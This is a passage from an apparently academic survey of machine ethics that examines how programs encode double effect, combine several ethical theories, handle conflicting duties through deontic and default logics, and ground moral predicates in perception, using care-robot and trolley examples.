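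Relabelling can change the result whichever definition a designer chooses. Berreby and colleagues criticize an earlier program by Pereira and Saptawijaya whose rules labelled the killing as iKill (intentional) in the push case and niKill (not intentional) in the switch case. Another rule forbade anything labelled iKill. The programmers had therefore decided whether each killing was intentional before the program ran, and changing one label would have removed the objection to the push.

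The counterfactual test has a similar weakness. In Saptawijaya and Pereira's next example, the agent pushes a heavy cart onto the looping track and then learns that a heavy man is inside. To defend the push under triple effect, the program checks whether the trolley would still have hit the man if the agent had not pushed him. The result is yes, because the program recorded the action as push(cart), so removing push(man) changes nothing. This agent's ignorance might well excuse it, but an agent that knew about the man would get the same result if its program also recorded the action as push(cart).

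Berreby and colleagues' program has no such labels, but its verdict depends on how the programmer divides up events. It treats the crash as a single event that both stops the trolley and kills the man. A programmer could split the crash into a collision, which stops the trolley, and a fatal injury, which follows. The collision would save the five without itself ending anyone's right to life, and the injury would prevent nothing. The program would then permit the push, although the story is the same.

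Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Galvão (2021), in *Doutrina do Duplo Efeito*, describes it as the challenge of explaining how intending an effect differs from merely foreseeing it. The bystander who pushes the man could say that he intends only to put a heavy body in front of the trolley, which doesn't require the man to die, and that he would be delighted if the man survived. Most people would reject this excuse, but it is hard to explain why the death is too close to the plan to be a side effect.

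Warren Quinn proposed asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further a purpose, even if harming them doesn't serve that purpose. This covers the push in the footbridge case, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's deletion test gives a similar result because it removes the whole person. But by Quinn's standard, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield others also uses himself as a means, whereas defenders of double effect usually describe his death as a side effect. Quinn's version allows such harm but requires a greater benefit to justify it.

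Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, rejects closeness as a criterion and relies on our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as a given action. On this view, pushing someone in front of a trolley is killing him, whatever the push was meant to achieve. A programmer would have to encode that understanding by choosing which events to represent and how to label them.

People's judgments about intention may already depend on their moral judgments. In Joshua Knobe's experiments, people were more likely to call an effect intentional when they disapproved of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who diverts a trolley onto a worker to save a rare wildflower. Many people might say that this person intended the worker's death, but not say so of someone who diverted the trolley to save five people. If designers rely on intuition to label effects as intended or unintended,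 the program may forbid an act because its designers already thought the act was wrong.

### Willing an act and willing its consequences

A logic's rules of inference can also erase the distinction between intended and foreseen effects. For example, under a rule of Olson's, anyone who wills something also wills whatever follows from it.

Applied to the switch case, the rule makes the bystander will the death. Let M be the maxim of throwing the switch to save the five, and let the background facts include that throwing it causes the death of the person on the side track:

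1. The bystander wills M, as the universal law test assumes.
2. M implies that she throws the switch, because acting on a maxim includes doing the act.
3. She therefore wills that she throws the switch.
4. Throwing the switch implies that the person dies, because a cause in this logic implies its effect.
5. She therefore wills that the person dies.

The same steps apply to any harm that follows from an act. If a programmer used Olson's "wills" as the doctrine's "intends", the intention condition would forbid every act known to cause harm, including the switch as well as the push.

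In classical logic, every statement implies every true statement. Olson's proofs also apply the rule to background facts, so an agent who wills anything wills every background fact, including deaths from before she was born. Restricting the rule to the effects of her own actions would prevent this, but she would still will the death on the side track.

Under Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's rules, an agent knows and believes whatever follows from what it knows and believes, but no such rule covers intention. The agent can therefore know that P₃ will die without intending his death. It can also intend to put him in front of the trolley without intending the trolley to hit him. A designer could add a limited rule, under which intending to crush someone implies intending to injure him, but intending to throw a switch does not imply intending its distant results. Someone would still have to decide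 which implications to include, and the problem of closeness leaves it disputed whether intending to push the man implies intending to kill him.

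## Reasoners that apply several theories to one case

The programs for Kant's ethics and for double effect each apply one theory. Other programs apply several theories to a single description of a situation. HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agent", is a software library that does this. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) gives three reasons for including several theories. More people might accept a plan that passes several principles. If the principles disagree, the robot can hesitate and ask someone. Designers can also give different robots different moral outlooks.

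Separating the description of a case from the ethical theory also saves work. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, complain that earlier programs often mixed the two, so programmers had to start again for each new dilemma or theory. Like LogiKEy's layers, the separation also makes theories easier to compare, because theories that share a description are applied to the same facts.

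### Principles as formulas over a causal model

A HERA model lists the available actions and their consequences as true-or-false statements. Each consequence has an equation that specifies its causes. The equations cannot form loops, so the program can work out every consequence of an action. Programmers also give actions and consequences whole-number utilities and list what the agent intends by each action. The program then checks whether the formula for an ethical principle is true in the model.

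In one test case, a care robot wants the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise. It tells him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The model is a chain of four equations:

false_belief := lie

motivated := false_belief

exercises := motivated

healthy := exercises

The false belief has a utility of −1, good health +5 and poor health −5. The robot intends only his health. Three principles give three different results:

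- The utilitarian principle permits only lying, which has the higher total.
- The Pareto principle forbids an option only if another is better in some respect and worse in none. Lying is better for Mr. Smith's health but worse for the truth of his beliefs, so the principle permits both lying and not lying.
- Double effect forbids the lie. Mr. Smith would not become healthy without the false belief, so the bad effect is a means to the good one.

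This test for causes gives an odd result in another case. A boat with four people aboard will sink unless the crew throws the heaviest person into the sea. HERA's version of double effect permits the throw. That person would have drowned anyway, so the program doesn't count the throw as a cause of the death.

The first HERA models recorded harms and benefits but not whom they affected. Lindner and Bentzen had to add people and goals before they could formalize Kant's ban on using someone merely as a means. They defined "means" in two ways. Pulling the switch in the trolley problem is permitted under the narrower definition but forbidden under the broader one, because no goal of the action benefits the person who dies.

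### Changing what counts as good

Berreby and colleagues' 2017 framework, like their trolley program, keeps ethics out of its account of events and causes. It divides the ethics into a model of the Good, which assigns values to events, and a model of the Right, which determines which actions are permissible.

The test case is a doctor choosing between three experimental treatments, each for 100 patients. One of the treatments, Gamma, kills thirty patients, and thirty of its cures depend on their organs.

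| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Total if helpfulness is good | Total if respecting the right to life is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

If the doctor values helpfulness, each cure counts as +1, each death as −1 and each unchanged patient as 0. Act utilitarianism then selects Gamma. In the rights version, any event that involves people counts as good unless it violates their right to life, so each unchanged patient counts as +1. Act utilitarianism now selects Alpha, the only treatment that kills more patients than it cures, although the rule for choosing an action is the same. Double effect forbids Gamma in both versions, because the deaths produce some of the cures, but it permits Alpha only in the rights version.

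### Feature lists and constraints on a planner

Rautenbach and Keet's *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) describes each theory in a short file, using the same fields for all of them. The fields record whether the theory judges acts by their consequences, whose interests count, and what its principles are. Another field sets how drunk or distressed someone can be before the machine discounts their requests. The files cover utilitarianism, egoism, Kantianism and a Christian divine command theory. A separate reasoning program would have to apply them.

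One example is Mia, an injured alcoholic who asks her care robot for another drink. The egoist argument, which considers only Mia's interests, is against serving the drink, because drinking harms her and she is too drunk for her request to count. The Kantian argument is for serving it, because refusing would override her choice. The divine command file has no principle that applies.

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, instead use the theory to limit what a planner may do:

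maximize V(π) subject to ρ(π),

where π is a policy, V(π) measures how well it completes the task, and ρ(π) is true if the policy satisfies the moral principle. The principle applies to the whole policy, so the planner can take account of what a move now will lead to later. Svegliato and colleagues wrote three versions:

- **Divine command theory:** the policy must have no chance of entering a forbidden state.
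- **Prima facie duties:** each neglected duty carries a penalty, and the expected total must stay within a set tolerance.
- **Virtue ethics:** in each state, the policy must choose an action that a moral exemplar took in that state.

They tested these on a simulated self-driving car. The loss compared with the best policy without a moral constraint ranged from about 7%, for the duties with the loosest tolerance, to 94%, for a virtue version that avoided highways and crowded places. In a small study, seven planning and robotics experts tried to make the car meet a set of moral requirements. When they stated the requirements as duties, they took an average of 24 minutes and all their policies met the requirements. When they changed the planner's rewards instead, they took 45 minutes and most of the policies either broke the requirements or were needlessly slow.

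### The care robot under four principles

HERA's equations have no probabilities, so suppose the care robot can predict the evening with certainty. If it tells the nurse, the nurse persuades the patient to take the dose on time. If it reminds the patient in an hour, the patient is annoyed but takes the dose late. If it stays silent, the patient misses the dose and has a bad night. Suppose the utilities are −3 for the nurse learning the secret, −1 for the annoyance, +5 for a dose on time, +2 for a late dose and −4 for a missed dose. The total utility is then 2 for telling the nurse, 1 for the reminder and −4 for silence.

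| Principle | Silence | Reminder | Telling the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| No one merely as a means | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Double effect | Not applicable | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Least bad consequence | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |

The ban on using someone merely as a means, in Lindner and Bentzen's narrower version, again permits telling the nurse for the sake of the patient's health. Double effect forbids it because the nurse's learning the secret is both a harm and the means of getting the patient her dose. The annoyance from the reminder is only a side effect, since the reminder would work without it. HERA does not apply double effect to silence, because in its models refraining from action directly causes nothing. The principle of least bad consequence, which Berreby and colleagues include in their framework,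 compares only the worst consequence of each option. The worst consequences are −4, −3 and −1, so the principle permits only the reminder.

Small changes to the model can change these verdicts. If the designers assign the −3 to the patient's distress instead of to the nurse's learning the secret, double effect now permits telling the nurse, because the plan doesn't depend on the distress. The other verdicts stay the same. If the designers record that persuading the patient takes the nurse some effort, the ban on using people merely as a means now forbids telling her, because her effort achieves a goal that doesn't benefit her. Most people would reply that helping patients is her job, but the model cannot represent her consent to do it.

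### What to do when the theories disagree

Svegliato and colleagues suggest that designers could resolve conflicts by requiring a policy to satisfy several frameworks at once. In the care case this leaves the robot with no permissible option, because the utilitarian principle permits only telling the nurse, which double effect forbids.

Designers could instead rank the theories. The robot reminds the patient if double effect ranks above the utilitarian principle, and tells the nurse if the order is reversed. A strict ranking assumes that no gain under a lower theory can make up for a loss under a higher one. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequences with Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and can either wait for a delivery or steal some from his neighbour Carla. If Carla's welfare ranks first, Hal must wait, because stealing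 puts her at some risk. If his own welfare ranks first, any chance of saving him justifies the risk to her.

Kolker and colleagues' planner also accepts theories of equal rank. It looks for the plan least likely to end in an outcome that is objectionable in hindsight under at least one theory, provided the objection was foreseeable. In a small version of the case, Hal has an 84% chance of dying if he waits. If he steals, the expected number of deaths, counting both people, is 0.5. Waiting is objectionable under utilitarianism if Hal dies, but stealing is objectionable under a ban on stealing whatever the outcome. The planner therefore chooses waiting, which has an 84% chance of a foreseeable objection compared with 100% for stealing, even though waiting leads to more deaths on average. In a larger version, with separate theories for Hal's and Carla's welfare, the planner chose stealing even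 after the researchers added the ban.

A vote would select the reminder, which three of the four principles permit. But the result depends on which theories the designers include. If they added two more versions of utilitarianism that permit only telling the nurse, telling her would win by four votes to three. A simple vote also doesn't account for how much is at stake under each theory. Kolker and colleagues describe a system by Ecoffet and Lehman that gives theories a limited number of votes to use across decisions, so that each theory's votes can be saved for the decisions that matter most under it.

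A third method weights each theory by credence, meaning how confident someone is in the theory, or what share of the public supports it. The robot chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ c(t) × t(a),

where c(t) is the credence in theory t and t(a) is the score that t gives to a. This assumes that the theories' scores share a common unit. Suppose a designer is almost certain of utilitarianism, with the totals above, but gives a credence of one in a thousand to a theory that scores breaking a confidence at −1000 and everything else at 0. That is just enough to make the reminder beat telling the nurse. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, describe such results as fanatical, because a theory with little support has an outsized effect. Rescaling every theory to the same range would limit this, but a theory that sees little at stake would then count as much as one that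 sees a catastrophe.

Szabo and Modgil also argue that credences should depend on the situation. In their example, a small firefighting robot can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many people may need if a blockade continues. It lacks the time and computing power to forecast the blockade well, so utilitarianism should count for less when the robot evaluates saving the insulin. They adjust the credences separately for each action, which can lead the robot to choose an action that every theory ranks lower.

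For example, suppose utilitarianism scores the insulin at 10 and the patient at 9, and a duty-based theory scores them at 2 and 1. With equal credence in each theory, the insulin wins by 6 to 5. If the credence in utilitarianism falls to 10% for the insulin only, the insulin's score drops to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and the patient wins even though both theories score the insulin higher. Szabo and Modgil defend this kind of reversal as a variation on Simpson's paradox, a statistical effect in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. But unreliable forecasts are a reason to distrust the utilitarian score of 10, not a reason to replace it with another theory's lower score.

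HERA deals with uncertainty about values rather than about theories. In one example, a robot doesn't know whether people value cake or death. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a killing, its confidence that baking a cake is permissible rises from 50% to 80% under the utilitarian principle and from 75% to 96% under the Pareto principle. The robot's designers would still have to decide which principle to follow.

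The last method is to ask a person, which is why Rautenbach and Keet's design reports conflicts to the user. This method assumes that someone is available in time and will judge better than the robot. In the care case, the obvious person to ask is the nurse, but that would reveal the secret. Asking the patient would amount to reminding her. The robot could ask an ethics adviser without naming the patient, but it would in effect be staying silent until the answer came.

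### Whether one model can state every theory fairly

A shared model gives every theory the same facts, but it may leave out facts that one of them needs. Berreby and colleagues' version of Kant's second formulation forbids any action that causes an event involving people unless that event is the action's aim. This rule forbids all three treatments, which seems plausible because all three kill people. But it would also forbid a drug that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged, because leaving that patient unchanged is an event that involves a person and isn't the aim.

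Rautenbach and Keet's Kantian file reduces the theory to two principles, "universallyWillable" and "mereMeans", so the reasoning program would need its own test for each. In their Kantian argument about Mia, they also ignore how drunk she is, although their Kantian file includes a limit for drunken requests. Applying that limit might have removed the disagreement with the egoist. They leave out intentions, although they describe divine command theory as concerned with them.

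Programs named after different theories can also differ very little. In Svegliato and colleagues' driving tests, one divine command version forbids speeding, and forbids normal speed where there are many pedestrians. One virtue version copies drivers who keep to normal speed on quiet roads and slow down on busy ones. The two have the same cost on all three routes because they amount to nearly the same traffic rules. The virtue version does not represent a driver's character or reasons, and it permits no action in a state that the drivers it copies never visited. Svegliato and colleagues say their versions are simplified, and leave utilitarianism and Kantianism for later work.

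One remedy is to add what each theory needs. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, extend the planner with a moral community, the group whose interests count. *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021) keeps a common account of events but specifies the further information each principle requires. Kolker and colleagues let each theory use its own measure of moral worth, such as a number for well-being or a yes or no for breaking the law. But each theory must still be able to rank outcomes and combine them with probabilities. Utilitarianism already does this, but Kant's universal law test applies to the agent's maxim, and two agents can reach the same outcome by acting on different maxims.

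## When the encoded rules conflict

Two rules can conflict even when they come from the same code. Suppose the hospital tells its care robot to keep patients' confidences and to report any missed dose that could be dangerous. A patient refuses a medicine that prevents seizures, even after a reminder, and asks the robot not to tell the nurse. Both rules apply, but the robot can obey only one.

### From two duties to a contradiction

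Let A stand for "the robot keeps the secret", B for "the robot reports the missed dose", and ◇ for "the robot can do". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* uses two widely accepted principles to derive a contradiction from such a case. "Ought implies can" means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Agglomeration means that anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both.

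1. OA, from the rule about confidences
2. OB, from the rule about missed doses
3. ¬◇(A ∧ B), from the facts of the evening
4. O(A ∧ B), from 1 and 2 by agglomeration
5. ◇(A ∧ B), from 4 by "ought implies can"
6. Contradiction between 3 and 5

A designer could block this proof by dropping either principle, but another proof uses neither. Reporting the dose makes it impossible to keep the secret, so if a duty to do something extends to whatever doing it necessarily involves, the duty to report (OB) implies a duty not to keep the secret (O¬A). The robot then both ought and ought not to keep the secret, which axiom D of standard deontic logic rules out.

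In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. From p, a program can infer "p or q", whatever q is. If it has also derived ¬p, it can conclude q. Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello proposed that a robot perform only actions it can prove permissible. If such a robot derived a contradiction from its rules, it could prove that any action is permissible.

Removing axiom D does not solve the problem, as Wright shows in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*. OA and O¬A combine into O(A ∧ ¬A). Everything follows from A ∧ ¬A, so if duties extend to whatever follows from them, everything is obligatory. The program no longer contradicts itself, but a duty to do everything still gives the robot no guidance.

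### Consistent rules that still conflict

The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that rules can produce such conflicts without being inconsistent. She called a set of rules consistent if, in some possible world, people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises. The hospital's two rules are consistent in this sense, because in some possible world no patient ever asks the robot to hide a dangerous refusal.

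Legal rules can conflict in a similar way. A defence lawyer has to keep a client's disclosures secret but also has to tell the court if the client commits perjury. These rules are consistent in Marcus's sense, since a lawyer can obey both if no client lies under oath, but this does not help a lawyer whose client has just done so. In Wright's example, one law requires drivers to stop at stop signs and another forbids stopping in front of military bases. Drivers can obey both laws unless a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base.

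A single rule can also conflict with itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children he will kill, and says he will kill both if she refuses. She has the same duty to protect each child.

### Whether genuine dilemmas exist

Philosophers disagree about whether a conflict can leave someone with no right option. In a genuine dilemma, an agent ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. Plato's case of a borrowed weapon whose owner has lost his mind is a conflict but not a dilemma, because preventing harm clearly matters more than returning property. Jean-Paul Sartre described a harder case, in which a student wanted to fight the Germans after they killed his brother in 1940, but his mother depended on him.

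Kant, John Stuart Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory leaves no genuine dilemmas. Bernard Williams challenged this in 1965. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) explains that Williams thought moral conflicts come from the facts, not from logic. Agamemnon has a duty as a commander to further his expedition and a duty as a father not to kill his daughter. These duties conflict only because a goddess is delaying his ships until he sacrifices his daughter. Williams held that people in this position think they ought to do each thing, but not that they ought to do both. He therefore rejected agglomeration, the principle that if someone ought to do each of two things, they ought to do both.

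Williams and Marcus also appealed to guilt. Sartre's student would feel guilty whether he stayed or left, and the feeling would be appropriate. If guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, he does wrong either way. Opponents reply that this argument assumes its conclusion, because the appropriate feeling may be regret. An army medic who has to amputate a leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain but has done nothing wrong.

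Opponents add that failing to see which duty is stronger does not show that neither is stronger. If the duties are equal, opponents can say that the agent's duty is to fulfil one or the other. This answer seems right when a rescuer can save only one of two drowning swimmers. Some philosophers find it less convincing when every option is forbidden, as in Sophie's case.

If the opponents are right, a robot that finds all its options forbidden has a faulty or unfinished program. Its designers should look for the missing exception or priority, or let the robot choose freely between equal duties. If Williams and Marcus are right, better rules will not remove every conflict, so the robot also needs a way to act when every option breaks a duty. It should then record the duty it broke, and perhaps tell the patient that it informed the nurse and why. The opponents could accept this last step too,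 since Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a minor promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to the person they let down.

Some conflicts are avoidable. If the robot promises secrecy when it already knows the missed dose is dangerous, it creates the conflict itself. It could instead tell patients in advance which secrets it will not keep. But a robot that has already made the promise still has to decide what to do next, much like the agent in Chisholm's paradox.

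### Ranking the rules or weighing the duties

The simplest engineering answer is to rank the rules, as Asimov did. If reporting dangerous missed doses ranks above confidentiality, the robot tells the nurse. But the ranking has to hold in every case, and few pairs of moral rules work that way. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but keeping an important promise can matter more than preventing a slight harm. Ranking also can't resolve Sophie's dilemma, because her conflicting obligations come from the same rule.

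Ross listed seven prima facie duties: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm, and improving oneself. In his theory, the strongest duty varies from case to case, and people use intuition to decide which it is. Anderson and colleagues objected that people could then justify whatever they already wanted to do, and built a program, MedEthEx, to learn a more definite procedure from experts' judgments.

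MedEthEx covers one kind of dilemma. A competent adult has refused a recommended treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scores both actions on three duties: preventing harm, doing good, and respecting autonomy. The possible scores allow 18 different cases, and the researchers trained it on these four:

| Treatment refused | Patient's reason | Right action | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
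|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a probably fatal infection | Long-standing religious belief | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Medicine to ease the symptoms of a virus | False rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life | Belief that the cancer has gone | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery for a large facial growth | Resignation that probably stems from depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

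The last three columns give the right action's score minus the other action's score. From these cases, the program learned to prefer one action to another if the differences h (harm), g (good) and a (autonomy) meet at least one of four conditions:

- a ≥ 3
- h ≥ −1, g ≥ −3 and a ≥ −1
- h ≥ 1 and a ≥ −2
- g ≥ 3 and a ≥ −2

In words, the health worker should try again only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Under this principle, the worker accepts the refusal in 11 of the 18 cases and tries again in the other seven.

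Outside those cases, it can contradict itself. Suppose two actions score the same on good and autonomy, but one scores one point better on harm. The difference on harm is 1 or −1, depending on which action is compared with which, and the other two differences are 0. Both sets of differences meet the second condition, so each action ranks above the other. This cannot happen in the original dilemma, where the autonomy scores always differ by at least two points.

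The care robot would need new training cases anyway, because MedEthEx doesn't cover telling a third person. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that the program can learn a principle only where experts agree on the answers. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* proposes that a properly programmed machine may eventually have just one duty, to bring about enough expected welfare. This would eliminate conflicts between duties but bring back the difficulty of measuring welfare.

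*Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each norm a weight and multiplies it by how badly an action violates the norm. A filter then searches for an action that keeps the total violation low while staying as close as possible to the machine's original plan. This method selects an action even if every option breaks some norm. But if telling the nurse and staying silent have the same weighted violation, the robot does whichever is closer to its original plan, and that closeness is not a moral reason for choosing it.

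### Horty's default logic

John Horty, whose logic of agency Bringsjord and colleagues used, developed a way to reason with rules that have exceptions and different strengths. Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, treats moral reasons as the premises of default rules, which hold unless something defeats them. The care robot has two:

δ₁: if the patient asks for confidence, do not tell the nurse.

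δ₂: if a missed dose is dangerous, tell the nurse.

A scenario is a set of defaults that the robot might follow. Relative to a scenario, Horty sorts the defaults as follows:

- A default is **triggered** if its premise is true, given the facts and the scenario's conclusions.
- It is **conflicted** if the facts and the scenario's conclusions imply the opposite of its own conclusion.
- It is **defeated** if a stronger triggered default supports the opposite conclusion.

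A default is binding if it is triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated. An acceptable scenario contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. Horty adds a condition to exclude circular support, such as believing A because of the rule "if A, then A".

Suppose δ₂ is stronger. The patient's request and the dangerous missed dose trigger both defaults, and δ₂ defeats δ₁. Of the four possible scenarios, only the one containing only δ₂ is acceptable, so the robot tells the nurse. No contradiction arises, because the robot never draws the defeated rule's conclusion.

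If neither default is stronger, following δ₁ alone and following δ₂ alone are both acceptable scenarios. Horty describes three responses. The robot can pick one scenario arbitrarily. It can treat the conclusion of each as a duty, so that it ought to tell the nurse and ought not to. Or it can accept only what follows in both scenarios, which leaves it with no duty either way. According to a review of Horty's later book *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, deriving a duty from any one acceptable set of conclusions allows moral conflicts. This corresponds to Williams's view, while accepting only shared conclusions is closer to the opponents' view. If a robot can save only one of two people, for example, both scenarios imply that it saves one or the other, so its duty is to save one or the other.

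The logic can also distinguish a reason that someone sets aside from one that a stronger reason outweighs. Suppose a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders the soldier not to, and a colonel tells the soldier to ignore the major. The major's order no longer counts, so the captain's order stands, even though a captain ranks below a major. Similarly, a patient could release the robot from a promise of secrecy.

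The priorities can come from the rules' authority or specificity, and the robot can derive them from further defaults, but somebody still has to supply the starting points. Some sets of defaults have no acceptable scenario, for instance if one rule supports A and a stronger rule makes A a reason for not-A.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes an agent that learns its defaults and priorities from corrections. The simulated agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It should not push people off the bridge and should rescue anyone who has fallen into the water. A moral judge corrects the agent when it misses a reason or puts the wrong duty first. The judge could be a group of people affected by the system, but in the experiments it was a rule-based program. The agent in these experiments learned to infer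 its duties and act on them.

A learned priority can still be a bad one. Dargasz considers an agent that ranks rescue above not pushing, and so pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person. She calls its reasoning arguably sound, but the push puts a second person in danger of drowning, because people who fall in cannot get out unaided. The priority alone gives the agent no way to compare its chances of saving each of them, and Dargasz discusses as a weakness of the approach that it neglects consequences and probabilities.

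### Logics that tolerate conflict

Some logicians accept that duties conflict and change the logic to limit what follows from a conflict. Paraconsistent logics let a statement be both true and false, which stops a contradiction from implying everything, but they also lose some ordinary inferences. Suppose Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and he ought not to fight. He evidently ought to perform alternative service, but most of these logics cannot derive this. If "Smith fights" can be both true and false, then "Smith fights or serves" and "Smith does not fight" can both be true even though "Smith serves" is simply false.

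Williams's rejection of agglomeration fails on the same example, as Beirlaen shows, because the proof has to combine Smith's two duties before it can draw the conclusion. Beirlaen therefore proposes combining duties only when the agent can fulfil both:

If OA and OB, then ◇(A ∧ B) → O(A ∧ B).

Smith can satisfy both requirements by performing alternative service, so the proof works again. The care robot never derives a duty to both keep the secret and report the dose, because it cannot do both.

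This repair still depends on how the programmer writes the conflict. Let T mean "the robot tells the nurse" and M mean "the robot mops the ward", and suppose the program contains both OT and O¬T. If duties extend to whatever follows from them, OT implies O(T ∨ M). The robot can satisfy both T ∨ M and ¬T by mopping the ward without telling the nurse, so the restricted rule allows the program to combine these duties into O((T ∨ M) ∧ ¬T), which implies OM. In the same way, the program can derive a duty to do anything compatible with not telling the nurse.

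Beirlaen suggests that such problems might be avoided by writing the conflict as two distinct duties, OA and OB, which only the facts make incompatible, but leaves the details for later work. This works only if the program does not extend duties to their practical consequences as well as their logical ones. If it does, the same proof still works, because reporting the dose breaks the confidence. A robot that plans its actions would often need to reason about practical consequences.

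### Exposing the conflict and repairing the code

Wright objects that these logics let a machine work around a conflict without requiring anyone to resolve it. Following Kant's philosophy of law, Wright argues that enforceable laws must be consistent, and that a legitimate public authority should settle disputed rights. A machine should therefore expose a conflict so that lawmakers or judges can resolve it.

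Wright implements this in answer set programming. In one example, the law requires punishing killers and forbids punishing minors, and a minor has killed someone. Each rule applies unless the program makes an exception to it in this case. The solver finds three consistent readings, which make an exception to the rule about killers, the rule about minors, or both. Another line of code requires a ruling on whether to punish, which eliminates the reading with both exceptions. The two remaining readings show that the rules conflict and which one needs an exception under each ruling.

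For the care robot, the same method produces one reading in which the robot tells the nurse and another in which it stays silent. If the hospital chooses the first, programmers add an exception to the confidentiality rule for dangerous missed doses, and the program then produces a single answer. Wright shows this for a conflict between the law against murder and the right to self-defence.

The method needs someone with the authority to decide, and that person may not be available when the patient refuses her dose. Each rule that the program may qualify also doubles the number of combinations to consider, so 20 such rules give more than a million before the solver eliminates any. It is therefore better to find conflicts before the robot starts work.

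Wright's program analyses a situation that someone has already described, but a model finder can search for the situation. Asking it whether the rules are consistent would reveal nothing, because the hospital's rules are. Designers should instead ask for a situation in which every option breaks a rule:

∃s ∀a ∃r Breaks(a, r, s),

where s is a situation that the background facts allow, a is an option available in it, and r is a rule. With one patient and two options, the search covers four situations:

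| Dangerous missed dose? | Request for confidence? | Options that obey both rules |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Telling the nurse, staying silent |
| No | Yes | Staying silent |
| Yes | No | Telling the nurse |
| Yes | Yes | None |

The model finder returns the last situation, so the hospital can decide how to handle it before any patient is in it. After programmers add the exception, they can run the search again to check that the exception has removed the conflict without causing another.

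Checking the rules two at a time would miss some conflicts. If three duties each take 25 minutes, the robot can fit any two into an hour but not all three. The search for conflicts must also include enough people. If two patients on different floors need a dose at eight o'clock, the rule about punctual delivery conflicts with itself, and a search limited to one patient would miss this conflict.

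## Linking moral words to what a machine perceives

A model finder can show a hospital that its rules conflict when a patient hides a dangerous missed dose, but something else has to determine which missed doses are dangerous. Suppose the care robot's records wrongly list a seizure medicine as a vitamin. A theorem prover combines the rule "keep a secret unless the missed dose is dangerous" with the statement "this missed dose is not dangerous" and derives that the robot should stay silent. Every step of the proof is valid, but the patient has a seizure overnight. Similarly, a military robot that may attack only combatants can prove that it may shoot a farmer if it has mislabelled him as a combatant.

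### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

In a logic program, "harm" is a string of letters. The program would draw the same conclusions if its programmers replaced the word everywhere with "x17". In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how such symbols get their meaning, and called this the symbol grounding problem. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts his comparison of the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more Chinese words. Similarly, a programmer who adds the rule that causing pain is harm only links "harm" to more symbols. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Harnad's answer was that symbols get their meaning from a direct link to perception.

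Formal logic does not link moral words to what a machine perceives, as Stenseke (2023) notes in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*. A logical model can make the statement "the patient consents" true, but nothing in the model connects that statement to an actual patient.

Another difficulty is that many moral words both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call these thick concepts. For example, calling someone selfish for not sharing food both describes and criticizes them. Stenseke attributes to R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn the view that the two parts can be separated. If they can, a programmer could build a detector for the description and add the evaluation as a rule. Hilary Putnam and Bernard Williams thought the parts were inseparable. If they were right, there may be no list of neutral features that picks out exactly the selfish acts, and a detector built from neutral features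 would go wrong on new cases.

Stenseke allows an exception for very small domains. A toaster that can sense whether bread is underdone, done or burnt could use "this toast is bad" to state a fact about the toast.

### Physical, social and moral predicates

The predicates in a hospital's or an army's rules differ in what makes them true:

| Predicate | Examples | What makes it true |
|---|---|---|
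| Physical | The patient is on the floor; her blood oxygen is 85% | The state of her body or the room |
| Social | She is an inpatient; that building is a hospital | Rules, records and what people use things for |
| Moral | The treatment is degrading; the risk is excessive | The facts together with a moral standard |

A camera can detect the shape of a building, but a school becomes a hospital when doctors start treating patients in it, even if its shape stays the same. "Combatant" also depends on social facts, since a soldier who surrenders stops being a lawful target while wearing the same uniform. Applying "consent" requires detecting a physical event such as a nod, checking whether hospital rules let it authorize the treatment, and judging how much a frightened patient must understand for her nod to count.

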